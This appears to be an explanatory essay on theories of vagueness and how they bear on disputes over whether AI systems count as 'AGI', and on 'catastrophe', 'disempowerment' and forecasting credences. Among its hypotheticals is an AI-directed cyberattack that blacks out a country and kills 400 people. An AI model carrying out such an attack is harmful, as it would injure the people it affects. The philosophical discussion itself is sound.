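# Whether the choice among theories of vagueness matters for AI risk disputes

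## What do the theories of vagueness say about a borderline case of AGI?

A vague term, such as "tall", "heap" or "child", has borderline cases between the clear ones and no evident sharp boundary. In a borderline case, competent speakers who know all the other relevant facts still cannot settle whether the term applies. Several terms central to arguments about AI risk are vague, including "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "catastrophe" and "disempowerment". Philosophers have four main theories of what goes on in a borderline case, and the theories disagree even about whether a borderline claim can be true. It is much less obvious that this disagreement should change what anyone outside philosophy does, since a forecaster, a bettor or a judge might act the same way whichever theory is right.

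Disputes about AGI gained a concrete case on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he left it to the reader to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, and added "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, congratulated the company on X and wrote "AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) gives his post in full.

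Brockman's claim was more cautious than the headlines about it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that he presented it as a personal belief. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes both remarks. The hedge matters to anyone whose bet pays out on an announcement by OpenAI. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI existed, after Fridman proposed an unusual test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). On an earnings call in August, Huang called the whole milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's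 selling GPUs*.

### The evidence about GPT-6 Astra

Neither man's September statement gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society, a research association, made that complaint a week after the launch and then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. Much of the evidence in Astra's favour in the society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goal of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. OpenAI's figures include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored lower on some tests of multi-step agent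 work, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, and after testing Astra it said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole. Astra has not been directly tested on other abilities on the usual lists. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, but a different and more capable OpenAI model produced it, and Astra formalised and checked the proof. This is good evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do.

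### Ignorance, rival definitions and vagueness

Two people who have read all this may still disagree about whether Astra is AGI because they don't know what the system can do. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage once proposed ten very different tasks and counted success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. People who accept that test can still disagree about Astra if they don't know how many of the tasks it would complete. They could resolve that disagreement by running the tasks. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an everyday example of a case that is unclear only relative to one way of finding out. Nobody can tell by looking whether a certain boy is obese, so his mother measures his height and weight and calculates his body mass index.

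Or they may be using different definitions. OpenAI's founding definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nvidia's, as Fox Business reports it, is a system that passes professional and standardised tests across many fields with top-tier scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) starts from a psychometric model of human abilities. Musser interviewed two researchers who disagree for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer the idea of AGI, wants a system that reasons better than people do after reading far less than they have. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. They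 could end that part of the dispute by using a different word for each definition.

Vagueness is what remains after people have the facts and agree on what their words mean. Suppose a system outperforms people at most paid work but needs a person to correct it about once every five days. Even if everybody has read the logs and is using OpenAI's definition of AGI, it is still unclear whether the system is *highly* autonomous, as that definition requires. Further testing would not settle the question, and neither would asking the speakers which sense of the word they had in mind. Somebody could stipulate that "highly autonomous" means going a week without help, which would be sensible for some purposes, but this would replace the original question with a different one in the same words.

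The other terms have borderline cases too. Suppose an AI-directed cyberattack blacks out a mid-sized country for six days. Four hundred people die, mostly in hospitals and unheated homes, and life is back to normal within a month. Some would call that a catastrophe and others a very serious accident, and an exact timeline and casualty list would not settle the disagreement. A borderline case of "disempowerment" might be a parliament that keeps the legal right to overrule the AI system that drafts its budget but has not done so in eight years, because no member can follow the system's reasoning and every departure from the draft looks expensive. The people who elected that parliament have plainly lost something, but it is unclear whether they have lost their power over the budget.

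### The sorites argument

Borderline cases would be a minor nuisance if they did not generate a paradox. Its name, the sorites, comes from the Greek for "heap": one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. The same argument works on AI models. Picture a series of 500,000 models, all of them better than people at most economically valuable work. Each is a shade better than the one before in every respect, and in particular it can work one minute longer before a person has to step in. Model 1 needs help every minute. Model 500,000 runs for most of a year. Now argue as follows:

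1. Model 1 is not AGI.
2. For every number *n*, if model *n* is not AGI, then model *n* + 1 is not AGI either.
3. Therefore model 500,000 is not AGI.

The conclusion is false by OpenAI's definition, since a system that does most paid work better than people and runs unattended for most of a year is a clear case of AGI. The first premise is true, and the reasoning is just a long chain of ordinary inferences, so the problem seems to lie in the second premise. That premise looks harmless because one extra minute seems too little to make the difference, and people rely on it informally whenever they dismiss a new release as only slightly better than the last. But in classical logic, denying premise 2 amounts to claiming that for some *n*, model *n* is not AGI and model *n* + 1 is, so a single minute would make the difference. The argument also runs in reverse, starting from the last model and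 "proving" that model 1 is AGI.

Suppose that model 2,000, which works for about 33 hours, and every model below it are clearly not AGI, while model 12,000, which works for a little over eight days, and every model above it clearly are. The models in between are borderline. These cutoffs are invented, and they are too sharp because "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it causes trouble for all four theories below.

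### Four answers

Epistemicism is the view that a vague term has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. On this view, premise 2 is false, because there is a last model that is not AGI and a first model that is, one minute apart, and vagueness is our ignorance of where they are. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, explains the ignorance by a margin for error. The boundary depends in a practically unpredictable way on how a great many people use the word, and small differences in their usage would have moved it. Someone who drew the line in exactly the right place would therefore be right by luck, and so would not know where the boundary was. The view's appeal is that it keeps classical logic and the ordinary idea that a claim is either true or false.

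Most people find the hidden boundary incredible all the same. What in our loose talk about autonomy could possibly have picked out one minute over its neighbours? Williamson's reply is that speakers need not have picked it: if nothing steps in to make a claim true, it is false by default. Others press the point through attitudes weaker than knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several examples. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age, and it would be equally odd to worry that this morning's one-minute improvement was the one that produced AGI. The epistemicist has an answer here too. Anyone who bet against each of the 10,000 borderline steps in turn, and won every bet, would have left no place for the change from non-AGI to AGI to happen. (What credence to give each step, and whether ordinary probability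 applies to such claims at all, is a separate quarrel.)

Supervaluationists hold that our usage never picked out a boundary, and they ask what would be true however we drew one. A sharpening is a way of making a vague term precise that respects its clear cases. The series has 10,000 sharpenings, one for each place between model 2,000 and model 12,000 where the line could go. On this view, a sentence is clearly true only if it is true on every sharpening and clearly false only if it is false on every one; otherwise it is indeterminate. "Model 7,000 is AGI" is true on half of the sharpenings and false on the other half, so it is indeterminate, and nobody knows the answer because there isn't one. "Model 7,000 is AGI or it is not" is true on all of them. Premise 2 is false on all of them, since each sharpening draws its line somewhere. Yet no single step in the borderline region is clearly false.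 The step from model 7,000 to model 7,001, for instance, fails on only one of the 10,000 sharpenings, which partly explains why it looks harmless.

Supervaluationism is elegant because it keeps every theorem of classical logic without positing secret boundaries. But a supervaluationist has to accept that there is a last model that is not AGI, because every way of making "AGI" precise produces one, and also that it is not true of any particular model that it is the last. To many critics, the second claim seems to retract the first. Some familiar patterns of reasoning, including proof by contradiction, also stop being generally reliable once a sentence can fail to be true without being false.

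According to degree theory, if the models improve gradually, truth can change gradually too, and borderline claims are true to a degree between 0 and 1. If the degree to which "model *n* is AGI" is true rises evenly from 0 at model 2,000 to 1 at model 12,000, each minute adds 0.0001, and model 7,000 is AGI to degree 0.5. On a common rule, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of full truth by the amount that truth drops from its first part to its second. "Model 7,000 is not AGI" is true to degree 0.5 and "model 7,001 is not AGI" to degree 0.4999, so the conditional that links them is true to degree 0.9999. Premise 2 is only as true as its worst instance, so it is also true to degree 0.9999. Because this is very nearly full truth, degree theory explains better than either of the previous theories why people accept the premise. But the shortfalls add up,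 so after *k* borderline steps the argument guarantees a degree of only 1 − 0.0001*k*, which reaches 0 after all 10,000.

Some objections to degrees of truth concern compound sentences. On the usual rules, an "or" sentence is as true as its truer part, and an "and" sentence is as true as its less true part. So if "model 7,000 is AGI" is true to degree 0.5, then "model 7,000 is AGI or it is not" is also true only to degree 0.5, and so is the contradiction "model 7,000 is AGI and it is not". The rules also give the wrong result for hedges. Somebody who is reluctant to say that Astra is AGI will be happier to say that it is either AGI or something just short of it, but if each half is true to degree 0.5, the hedged claim is no truer than either half. Dorothy Edgington's version of the theory avoids these results by making degrees behave like probabilities, so that the degree of a compound no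 longer depends only on the degrees of its parts. Other critics object that the theory still draws sharp lines, such as the one between degree 0.5 and degree 0.5001, and that it draws a great many of them.

Contextualism is the view that where a vague term applies shifts with the purposes and standards of the conversation. A safety tester deciding whether a system may run over a weekend and an investor deciding what to fund can use "highly autonomous" with the same dictionary meaning and draw the line in different places, so contextualism is more than the observation that people have rival definitions. The line also moves within a single conversation. When people compare two neighbouring models, the relevant standards treat them alike, so the boundary is never between the two being compared. Every step of the sorites therefore seems true when someone considers it, although premise 2 as a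 whole is false under any one standard. This is very convincing as psychology. It predicts that people led along such a series will change their verdict at some point, and that when the questioner turns back, they will change their minds about cases they have already judged.

In 2003 the philosopher of language Jason Stanley raised what has become the standard objection to contextualism. The argument can be stated in a single sentence: "If model 7,000 is not AGI, then neither is model 7,001, and neither is model 7,002, and so on." Because "AGI" occurs only once and each "neither is" must pick up the standard it had there, the standard cannot shift partway through, yet the argument is as persuasive as before. Contextualists have replied that standards need not work like the reference of "I" or "here", which such constructions do hold fixed, and the dispute is unresolved. A second difficulty,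 which seems at least as serious, is that borderline cases remain even when the standard is completely fixed, just as some people are borderline tall even by comparison with eighteenth-century Frenchmen. For those cases the contextualist has to borrow an answer from one of the other three theories.

In the table, "this system" is a borderline model such as number 7,000. The contextualism row covers a version that keeps classical logic within each conversation.

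| Theory | Does "this system is AGI" have a truth value? | Could anyone know it? | Is "it is AGI or it is not" true? | Which sorites premise fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, true or false | No | Yes | Premise 2 is false, because one unknowable step is false |
| Supervaluationism | No, it is indeterminate | No, there is nothing to know | Yes, on every sharpening | Premise 2 is clearly false, though no single step is |
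| Degree theory | Yes, an intermediate degree (0.5 for model 7,000) | Nobody can know that it is AGI, since that is not fully true; the degree might be knowable | Only to degree 0.5, on the usual rules | Premise 2 falls slightly short of full truth, as does each borderline step |
| Contextualism | Yes, relative to a conversation's standard | Sometimes, if the standard settles the case | Yes, if the standard holds still | Premise 2 is false under any one standard, though each step seems true while under discussion |

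### Truths that hold on every sharpening

Some claims about borderline models are beyond dispute. Model 8,000 is better than model 7,000 in every respect, so if model 7,000 is AGI, model 8,000 is too. For the supervaluationist, both halves of that conditional are indeterminate, but the whole is clearly true, because any sharpening that draws the line low enough to include model 7,000 also includes model 8,000. Kit Fine, who worked out the supervaluationist theory of vagueness in the 1970s, called sentences like this penumbral truths. Another example is "No model is both AGI and not AGI."

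Penumbral truths are a good test of the rival theories. Epistemicists can easily accept them, since wherever the hidden boundary lies, the better model is past it if the worse one is. Contextualists can accept them as long as the standard doesn't change mid-sentence. Degree theorists have more trouble. Łukasiewicz's rule makes "if model 7,000 is AGI, so is model 8,000" fully true, because the second half is truer than the first. But the two parts of "model 7,000 is AGI and model 8,000 is not" are true to degrees 0.5 and 0.4, so on the usual rules the whole sentence is true to degree 0.4. That is far too high for a sentence no competent speaker would accept under any circumstances.

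The condition "better in every respect" matters because actual models seldom meet it. Astra trails Anthropic's Claude in some areas, as TechSpot noted, and leads it in others. So "if Astra is AGI, Claude is too" is not a penumbral truth, and neither is the converse, because one acceptable sharpening might give weight to the skills in which Astra leads and another to those in which Claude does. But if a successor beat Astra at everything, anybody who agreed with Huang in September would have to call that successor AGI as well.

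In an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is close to a penumbral truth. Suppose that every acceptable sharpening of "AGI" puts the first AGI among those three. Then "one of these three is the first AGI" is clearly true, while "Astra is the first AGI" may well be indeterminate. An epistemicist would say that one of the three was the first and that nobody will ever find out which. A supervaluationist can agree that one of them was the first but deny that there is an unknown fact about which one.

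## Why might the choice among the theories make no practical difference?

According to the convergence view, people should do the same things whichever theory of vagueness they hold. An epistemicist and a supervaluationist, for example, can buy the same software and worry about the same risks. Three arguments support this view. The theories disagree only about the borderline claim itself, people can ask what they want to know without using the disputed word, and it may be irrational to care about a borderline once they know the details.

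### Agreement on the details

Model 7,000 in the imaginary series works for 7,000 minutes, a little under five days, before a person has to step in. That number, the model's cost and the tasks it fails are the same under all four theories. Under all four, model 1 is not AGI and model 500,000 is. The theories differ only on the status of the claim that a model in the middle of the series is AGI.

Few practical decisions depend on that claim. Suppose a company wants to leave a model in charge of its payroll from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, which is 3,780 minutes. Model 3,000 can run for 3,000 minutes, so it would stop at eight on Sunday evening. Model 7,000 could continue for more than two days after Monday morning. Both are borderline cases of AGI, but only Model 7,000 can do the job, and that is true whichever theory of vagueness is correct.

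More generally, let *w* be a complete and precise description of how things might turn out, P(*w*) its probability, and V(*a*, *w*) the value of taking action *a* if *w* is true. The expected value of *a* is the sum, over every *w*, of P(*w*) × V(*a*, *w*). The action may affect the probabilities, but this doesn't change the argument. The sum has no term for whether anything counts as AGI, so people who agree on the probabilities and values will rank the options the same way, whatever they think about borderline cases.

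One worry is that the supposedly precise facts are vague too. For example, it is unclear whether a model "needs help" if a person only has to click a button marked "continue". This isn't very serious, because the company can count the clicks separately. A more serious worry is that V may not depend only on precise facts. If someone wants above all that AGI should not arrive before 2030, her V depends on the vague term "AGI", and she may read every log in 2029 and still not know whether AGI has arrived.

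### Dropping the word

She could start by restating the wish without the word. *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, recommends this whenever people may be arguing about language rather than the world. In his method of elimination, the two sides stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence they still disagree about. If they find one, and that disagreement is part of the original one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't, it probably was.

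Chalmers gives a rough test for whether a new dispute is part of an old one. The new dispute is part of the old if reasonable people who came to agree that the new sentence was true would then agree that the old one was true, and likewise for false. A disagreement about who has the authority to define the term doesn't count, because it affects the old dispute only through the word.

Suppose that Ruth says model 7,000 is AGI and Tomas says it isn't. They have read the same logs, agree on everything the model can do, and both use OpenAI's definition. The method then goes like this:

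1. They stop saying "AGI". They also give up "human-level AI" and "highly autonomous", which would bring the same argument back under another name.
2. They compare answers about the model's abilities. Can it finish a five-day job alone? Both say no, because it would stop 200 minutes short. Can it do most of what the firm's accountants do? Both say yes.
3. They compare answers about what to do. Suppose Ruth thinks the government should require a licence for such a model and Tomas thinks it shouldn't. They have found a real disagreement.
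4. They check whether it is part of the first one. If Tomas would call the model AGI once he was persuaded about the licence, and Ruth would stop calling it AGI once she was persuaded against, then they were arguing about the licence all along. If Tomas would say "license it by all means, but it isn't AGI", the licence is a separate issue, and probably a more useful one.
5. If they agree about the licence too, and about everything else they can think of, only the label is left.

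On Chalmers's view, a dispute like Ruth and Tomas's can be verbal even though they share a definition. He considers two epistemicists who know exactly how tall a man is but disagree about whether he is tall. On their own theory, they may mean the same thing by "tall", and one of them is right. Chalmers still counts the dispute as broadly verbal because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what the word means, and he holds that nothing important depends on knowing where the hidden boundary is. This is a strong form of convergence because it would hold even if epistemicists are right that the boundary exists.

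Chalmers argues that once people know everything else about a thing, and how a word is used, a true belief about whether the word applies to it adds nothing significant to their understanding. He thinks it would be fetishistic to value such a belief for its own sake. His argument would cover a true belief about whether model 7,000 is AGI.

Chalmers notes that the method of elimination has a limit. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. If they can't use the word "right", they will use "ought" instead. If they can't use any moral words, they can no longer state their disagreement, but they still seem to have one. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock, and he thinks that some disputes about consciousness are bedrock too. If Ruth and Tomas trace their disagreement back to whether people ought to let the model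 run unsupervised, elimination can take them no further. That question may also be vague, because moral concepts have borderline cases. Gamester points out in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* that some acts are neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible.

### Caring about a borderline

Andrew Bacon's *Vagueness and Thought* (2018) gives the most ambitious argument that the theories converge in practice. *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (Spencer 2022) restates his principle as the claim that if it is vague whether something is so, it is not rational to care intrinsically about whether it is so. Caring intrinsically means caring about a thing for its own sake. A patient cares whether a cancer test comes back positive, but only because of what the result indicates. If she learned for certain that she had no cancer, it would be irrational to go on caring about the test.

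Bacon's principle treats every vague matter like the test result. Before seeing a new model's logs, it is reasonable to care whether the model is AGI, because if a reliable person says it is, long unsupervised runs are more likely. Someone who has read the logs may still be unsure whether it is AGI, but should no longer care. Bacon accepts that every claim is true or false, even in a borderline case, so he isn't relying on there being no fact to care about. In the sum above, his principle requires V to be the same for any two outcomes that match in every precise respect. That would rule out the preference of the person who wants no AGI before 2030.

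Spencer rejects the principle but defends it against the objection that it seems absurd because pain, love, friendship and knowledge all have borderline cases, and people care about them for their own sake if they care about anything. Suppose that painfulness runs from 0 to 100, that a sensation between 20 and 30 is a borderline pain, and that you have one at exactly 25. You would prefer it to be lower. But given that it is 25, preferring that it not be a *pain* would amount to preferring that the threshold for pain be above 25 rather than below it, although the sensation would feel the same in either case. Spencer calls that preference bizarre, and says the same of wanting a relationship to count as a friendship after every precise fact about it is fixed.

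A bizarre preference need not be irrational. On a view that philosophers associate with David Hume, any intrinsic preference can be rational. If so, Bacon's principle fails everywhere. Even Bacon allows that someone might rationally care for its own sake whether a glass is at least 65.7% full, though not whether it is at least "pretty full". It is hard to see why the first preference is more sensible than the second.

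Spencer's main objection, which doesn't depend on such permissiveness, begins with an example from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. Darryl is minding his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Suppose he looks away for 31 seconds, which is a borderline case. Darryl can know exactly how long the lapse was and precisely how negligent it was, and still hope that he did nothing wrong. That hope wouldn't seem bizarre, and a father who didn't care would be more worrying. Someone who knows exactly how an experience felt can sensibly ask who cares whether it was a pain, but knowing that the lapse lasted exactly 31 seconds doesn't make it sensible to ask who cares whether it was wrong.

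Spencer also has a more formal argument, about which of two outcomes is morally better. In outcome *x* somebody has a short, intense pain, and in outcome *y* a long, mild one. Suppose the intensities are such that each is borderline better than the other. A person who defers to morality will prefer *x* if *x* is better and *y* if *y* is better:

- V(*x*, and *x* is better) > V(*y*, and *x* is better)
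- V(*y*, and *y* is better) > V(*x*, and *y* is better)

The precise facts about *x* are the same in both lines, and so are those about *y*. Under Bacon's principle, we should therefore ignore everything after the commas. That leaves V(*x*) > V(*y*) and V(*y*) > V(*x*), which can't both hold. To keep the principle, one must either deny that moral betterness has borderline cases of this kind or hold that a rational person sometimes may not defer to it, and neither option is attractive. Bacon's defender could say that rational people defer instead to some precise relation that always coincides with betterness, but they don't know which relation that is, and they wanted to do the better thing.

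Spencer's other exception is truth. In a draft of the paper, Spencer imagines people guessing the largest number of hairs that one could pluck from his head without making him bald. If between them they guess every candidate number, somebody is right, though nobody can learn who. One could run the same contest on the series of models, with 10,000 people each naming a different model as the last that is not AGI. Chalmers's remarks about fetishism suggest that it would be silly to want to be the one who is right, but Spencer disagrees. The theories differ on whether the contest has an unknown winner. Chalmers's answer seems right for most people, but it is less convincing for someone whose whole aim is accuracy, such as a forecaster.

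### "Catastrophe" and "disempowerment"

Spencer offers no general account of which vague matters are worth caring about for their own sake, and doubts that there is one. So each word has to be tested separately, by holding every precise fact fixed and asking whether it would still make sense to hope that the word doesn't apply.

The same is true of "catastrophe" as of "pain". In the imagined cyberattack that blacks out a country for six days and kills 400 people, everybody would prefer a shorter blackout and fewer deaths. But given those six days, those deaths and the month of recovery, hoping that the event was not a catastrophe is only hoping that the threshold for catastrophes is higher, which would help none of the victims. A minister might hope for a higher threshold because of the headlines, but then she cares about the headlines rather than the threshold itself.

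"Disempowerment" is harder to classify. Part of its meaning is quantitative: how often the parliament overrules the AI system that drafts its budget, how long the work would take without the system, and what that would cost. Once we know those facts, it would be odd to care whether they add up to a loss of power. But people who complain of disempowerment often mean that somebody else made a decision that was theirs to make, which is a moral complaint. Spencer's draft gives two other examples, about consent and rights. You might know precisely how you touched someone and still hope that they had consented, or know precisely how you stopped someone from using a life-saving measure and still hope that you had the right to.

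Now suppose the parliament handed over its budget by passing a 900-page bill that few members had read, so it is borderline whether it consented. A member who voted for the bill may know everything about that vote and still reasonably worry that she gave away something that was not hers to give. Counting how often parliament has overruled the system wouldn't resolve her worry, just as a stopwatch wouldn't help Darryl. Chalmers's method gives much the same result, because "How much control is left?" can replace part of the word, but "Was it rightly given up?" is a bedrock question.

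Bacon's argument therefore succeeds for catastrophe, but only in part for disempowerment. In the moral part, the theories might give different advice, because an epistemicist will say that the member either did wrong or didn't, while a supervaluationist may say that there is no answer. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) addresses the puzzle of how to choose when there is no answer.

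### Adopting a boundary without believing in one

People who reject epistemicism may still have good reason to reason as epistemicists do. In *When to think like an epistemicist*, Matthew Mosdell (2015) gives what he calls a "backhanded" defence of the theory. He argues that its formal commitments, such as a sharp boundary between bald men and the rest, come from good practical reasoning rather than metaphysical necessity. People need practical principles to connect classical logic with the vague situations they want it to represent, and in some situations the sensible principle is to treat every case as falling on one side or the other of a sharp line.

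A laboratory's security software might have a yes-or-no field marked "AGI" for each model and, if the entry is "yes", restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers a rival would need to copy it. If a supervaluationist engineer left the field blank for model 7,000, or a degree theorist entered 0.5, the software would have no instruction to follow. So the engineers choose a line, say one week without help, and then treat every model as being on one side or the other. They don't have to believe that the line already existed in English. A supervaluationist can regard the choice as picking one sharpening, and a degree theorist can regard it as picking a cutoff.

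This convergence concerns the form of the reasoning and doesn't fix where the line goes. Another laboratory could reason just as classically with a line at four days, and the two would then treat model 7,000 differently. The engineers also know where their line is, whereas epistemicists say nobody can know where the real boundary is. They know because they chose it, and they should choose it by asking what a thief could do with the model. Williams (2016), in *Vagueness as Indecision*, explores a more radical thesis that would make the engineers' problem practical from the start. On this thesis, being unsure whether a borderline thing is red or tall is just being unsure whether to treat it as red or tall.

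The case for thinking like an epistemicist also depends on the need for a yes-or-no answer. The software must give one, but a journalist describing model 7,000 can instead report that it runs for nearly five days.

### When something depends on the word

These arguments assume that people are free to stop using the disputed word. Often they aren't, because money, a duty or a reputation already depends on it. Chalmers acknowledges that whether an act was murder may in one sense be a verbal question, but that the answer can change someone's life, and he makes the same point about contracts and promises. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also carry a judgement, so what a community agrees to call an act affects how people regard whoever did it. "Catastrophe" carries a judgement too, and "AGI" carries prestige, which is one reason companies like to announce it.

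Suppose Ruth's company has promised to pay Tomas's company $50 million if model 7,000 is AGI. Ruth and Tomas still agree about the logs, but they can't tell from the logs who gets the money. They can stop saying "AGI" to each other, but the word stays in the contract. Bacon's principle doesn't help either, because neither of them has to care about AGI for its own sake. They care about the $50 million, and whether it changes hands is a precise fact.

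Chalmers discusses a prize that depends on a disputed word, and says that people who agree on the other facts can settle who has won by settling how the word is used. That works for rival definitions, because studying usage may well show that one of them is standard. But in a borderline case such as model 7,000, Ruth and Tomas could study usage for years and still not know whether she owes him the money.

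## How confident should a forecaster be in a claim that may turn out borderline?

Ruth and Tomas could read model 7,000's logs. A forecaster works before any logs exist, so she is unsure both what the best AI system will be able to do and whether such a system would be AGI. Suppose a forecasting site asks for her credence, her degree of confidence from 0 to 1, that there will be AGI by the end of 2028. For simplicity, she considers only three outcomes. She gives 40% to a system that is clearly AGI, 35% to one that clearly isn't, and 25% to model 7,000, a borderline case that is AGI on half of the sharpenings and, in degree theory, AGI to degree 0.5.

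People with different theories of vagueness can all accept those percentages, because they are credences in precise descriptions of what somebody builds. They can also agree that if she learns the system won't be a borderline case, her credence in AGI should be 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53. They disagree about what the 25% should contribute to the single number she gives the site.

### Two ways to get 0.525

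An epistemicist forecaster treats the boundary of "AGI" as one more unknown fact. Let *q* be her credence that model 7,000 is on the AGI side of it. Her credence in AGI by the date is then

0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × *q* + 0.35 × 0 = 0.40 + 0.25*q*.

At even odds, *q* is 0.5 and her credence that there will be AGI by the date is 0.525. Her credence that there won't be is 0.475, so the two add up to 1, as probability theory requires. But she can accept epistemicism without choosing even odds. If she thinks that people use "highly autonomous" rather strictly and sets *q* at 0.3, her credence in AGI by the date falls to 0.475, which makes it less likely than not.

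The forecaster can do this sum without believing in a hidden boundary. Lawry (2015) points out in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* that people learn words from experience and remain uncertain about the conventions for using them. A probability distribution over possible precise boundaries can represent that uncertainty.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith reaches 0.525 from degrees of truth. On his account, which Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out in order to reject, a person's credence in a claim is the degree of truth she expects it to have. She multiplies the claim's degree of truth in each outcome by her probability for that outcome, and adds the results:

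0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.525.

The arithmetic is the same as the epistemicist's, but the 0.5 is a degree of truth rather than a chance of truth. Smith wanted one formula for both vagueness and ordinary uncertainty. If no outcome is borderline, every degree of truth is 1 or 0 and the formula gives ordinary probabilities. If the forecaster already knows the outcome, her credence equals the claim's degree of truth.

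### Counting only clear truth

Hartry Field thinks a credence of 0.5 is the wrong response to a borderline case. Some details of the interior of a black hole may be impossible for anyone to discover, but they are still facts, and it makes sense to have a credence about them. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field finds it incredible that asking whether a borderline rich man is rich is anything like asking about those details. He thinks it is misguided even to speculate about the answer, and having a credence of 0.5 looks like a way of speculating.

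His rule is that credence in a claim should equal the probability that the claim is *clearly* true. The forecaster's credence in AGI by the date is therefore 0.40, and her credence in no AGI is 0.35. These add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is her probability that the outcome will be borderline. If she later learns that the system is model 7,000, both credences fall to 0.

Field still keeps classical logic. "There will be AGI by the date or there won't" is clearly true in all three outcomes, so the forecaster gives it credence 1, although her credences in its two halves add up to only 0.75. More strangely, she gives "there will be AGI" and "there will clearly be AGI" the same credence, 0.40, even though the second claim is stronger. Field distinguishes them by considering disbelief as well as belief. The forecaster has credence 0.35 that there won't be AGI, but 0.60 that there won't *clearly*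 be AGI.

Dietz, another philosopher of vagueness, objects that Field's rule amounts to revising probability theory. Under the rule, a forecaster's credences in a claim and its negation fix how likely she thinks the claim is to be indeterminate. In ordinary probability theory, she can give credence 0.5 to both "this coin landed heads" and "model 7,000 is AGI", and 0.5 to each negation, although only the second claim is borderline. Field accepts the revision. His rule gives ordinary probabilities whenever the forecaster is certain that a claim isn't borderline, and he thinks borderline claims should be treated differently from coins.

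A supervaluationist might represent the forecaster's opinion as the set of credences that the different sharpenings give, rather than as a single number. Each sharpening puts the line in a definite place, so ordinary probability applies. The 5,000 sharpenings that count model 7,000 as AGI give 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, and the other 5,000 give 0.40, so the set has just two members. If she spread her 25% evenly over all the borderline models, each sharpening would give a slightly different credence, and the set would run from 0.40 to 0.65 in tiny steps.

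| Account | AGI by the date | No AGI by the date | AGI, once she knows that the system is model 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over an unknown boundary, at even odds | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Smith's expected degree of truth | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Field's rule | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| One credence for each sharpening | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0 on half of the sharpenings, 1 on the other half |

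Other accounts give the same range. Field suggests that one could describe a person's attitude by an interval from her credence in the claim to 1 minus her credence in its negation, which here is again 0.40 to 0.65. Lawry uses two numbers, the probability that the claim is true and the probability that it is not false, which here are also 0.40 and 0.65.

A forecaster might also give a range because her evidence is thin. Asked whether any system will run for 10,000 minutes by the end of 2028, which is a fairly precise question, she might be willing to say only that her credence is between 0.40 and 0.65. Field distinguishes the two situations: an exact credence is optional for a precise claim but misguided for a borderline one. They also respond differently to evidence. The complete logs of every system would settle the question about 10,000 minutes, but if they showed that the best system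 was model 7,000, the range for "AGI" would *widen*, from 0.40–0.65 to 0–1. (How to act on such a range is a separate problem.)

### Combining two borderline claims

The two accounts that agreed on 0.525 disagree once the forecaster combines claims. Suppose 2028 has ended, model 7,000 was the best system, and it directed the cyberattack that blacked out a country for six days. "The blackout was a catastrophe" is also true to degree 0.5, and where the line for AGI falls is independent of where the line for catastrophes falls. How confident should she be that the system is AGI *and* the blackout was a catastrophe?

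If two claims each have a hidden boundary and a forecaster gives even odds on each claim, she should multiply the probabilities, as she would for two coins, and have a credence of 0.25 that both are true. Smith keeps degree theory's usual rule for "and", which takes the lower of the two values, so on his view her credence in the combined claim should be 0.5.

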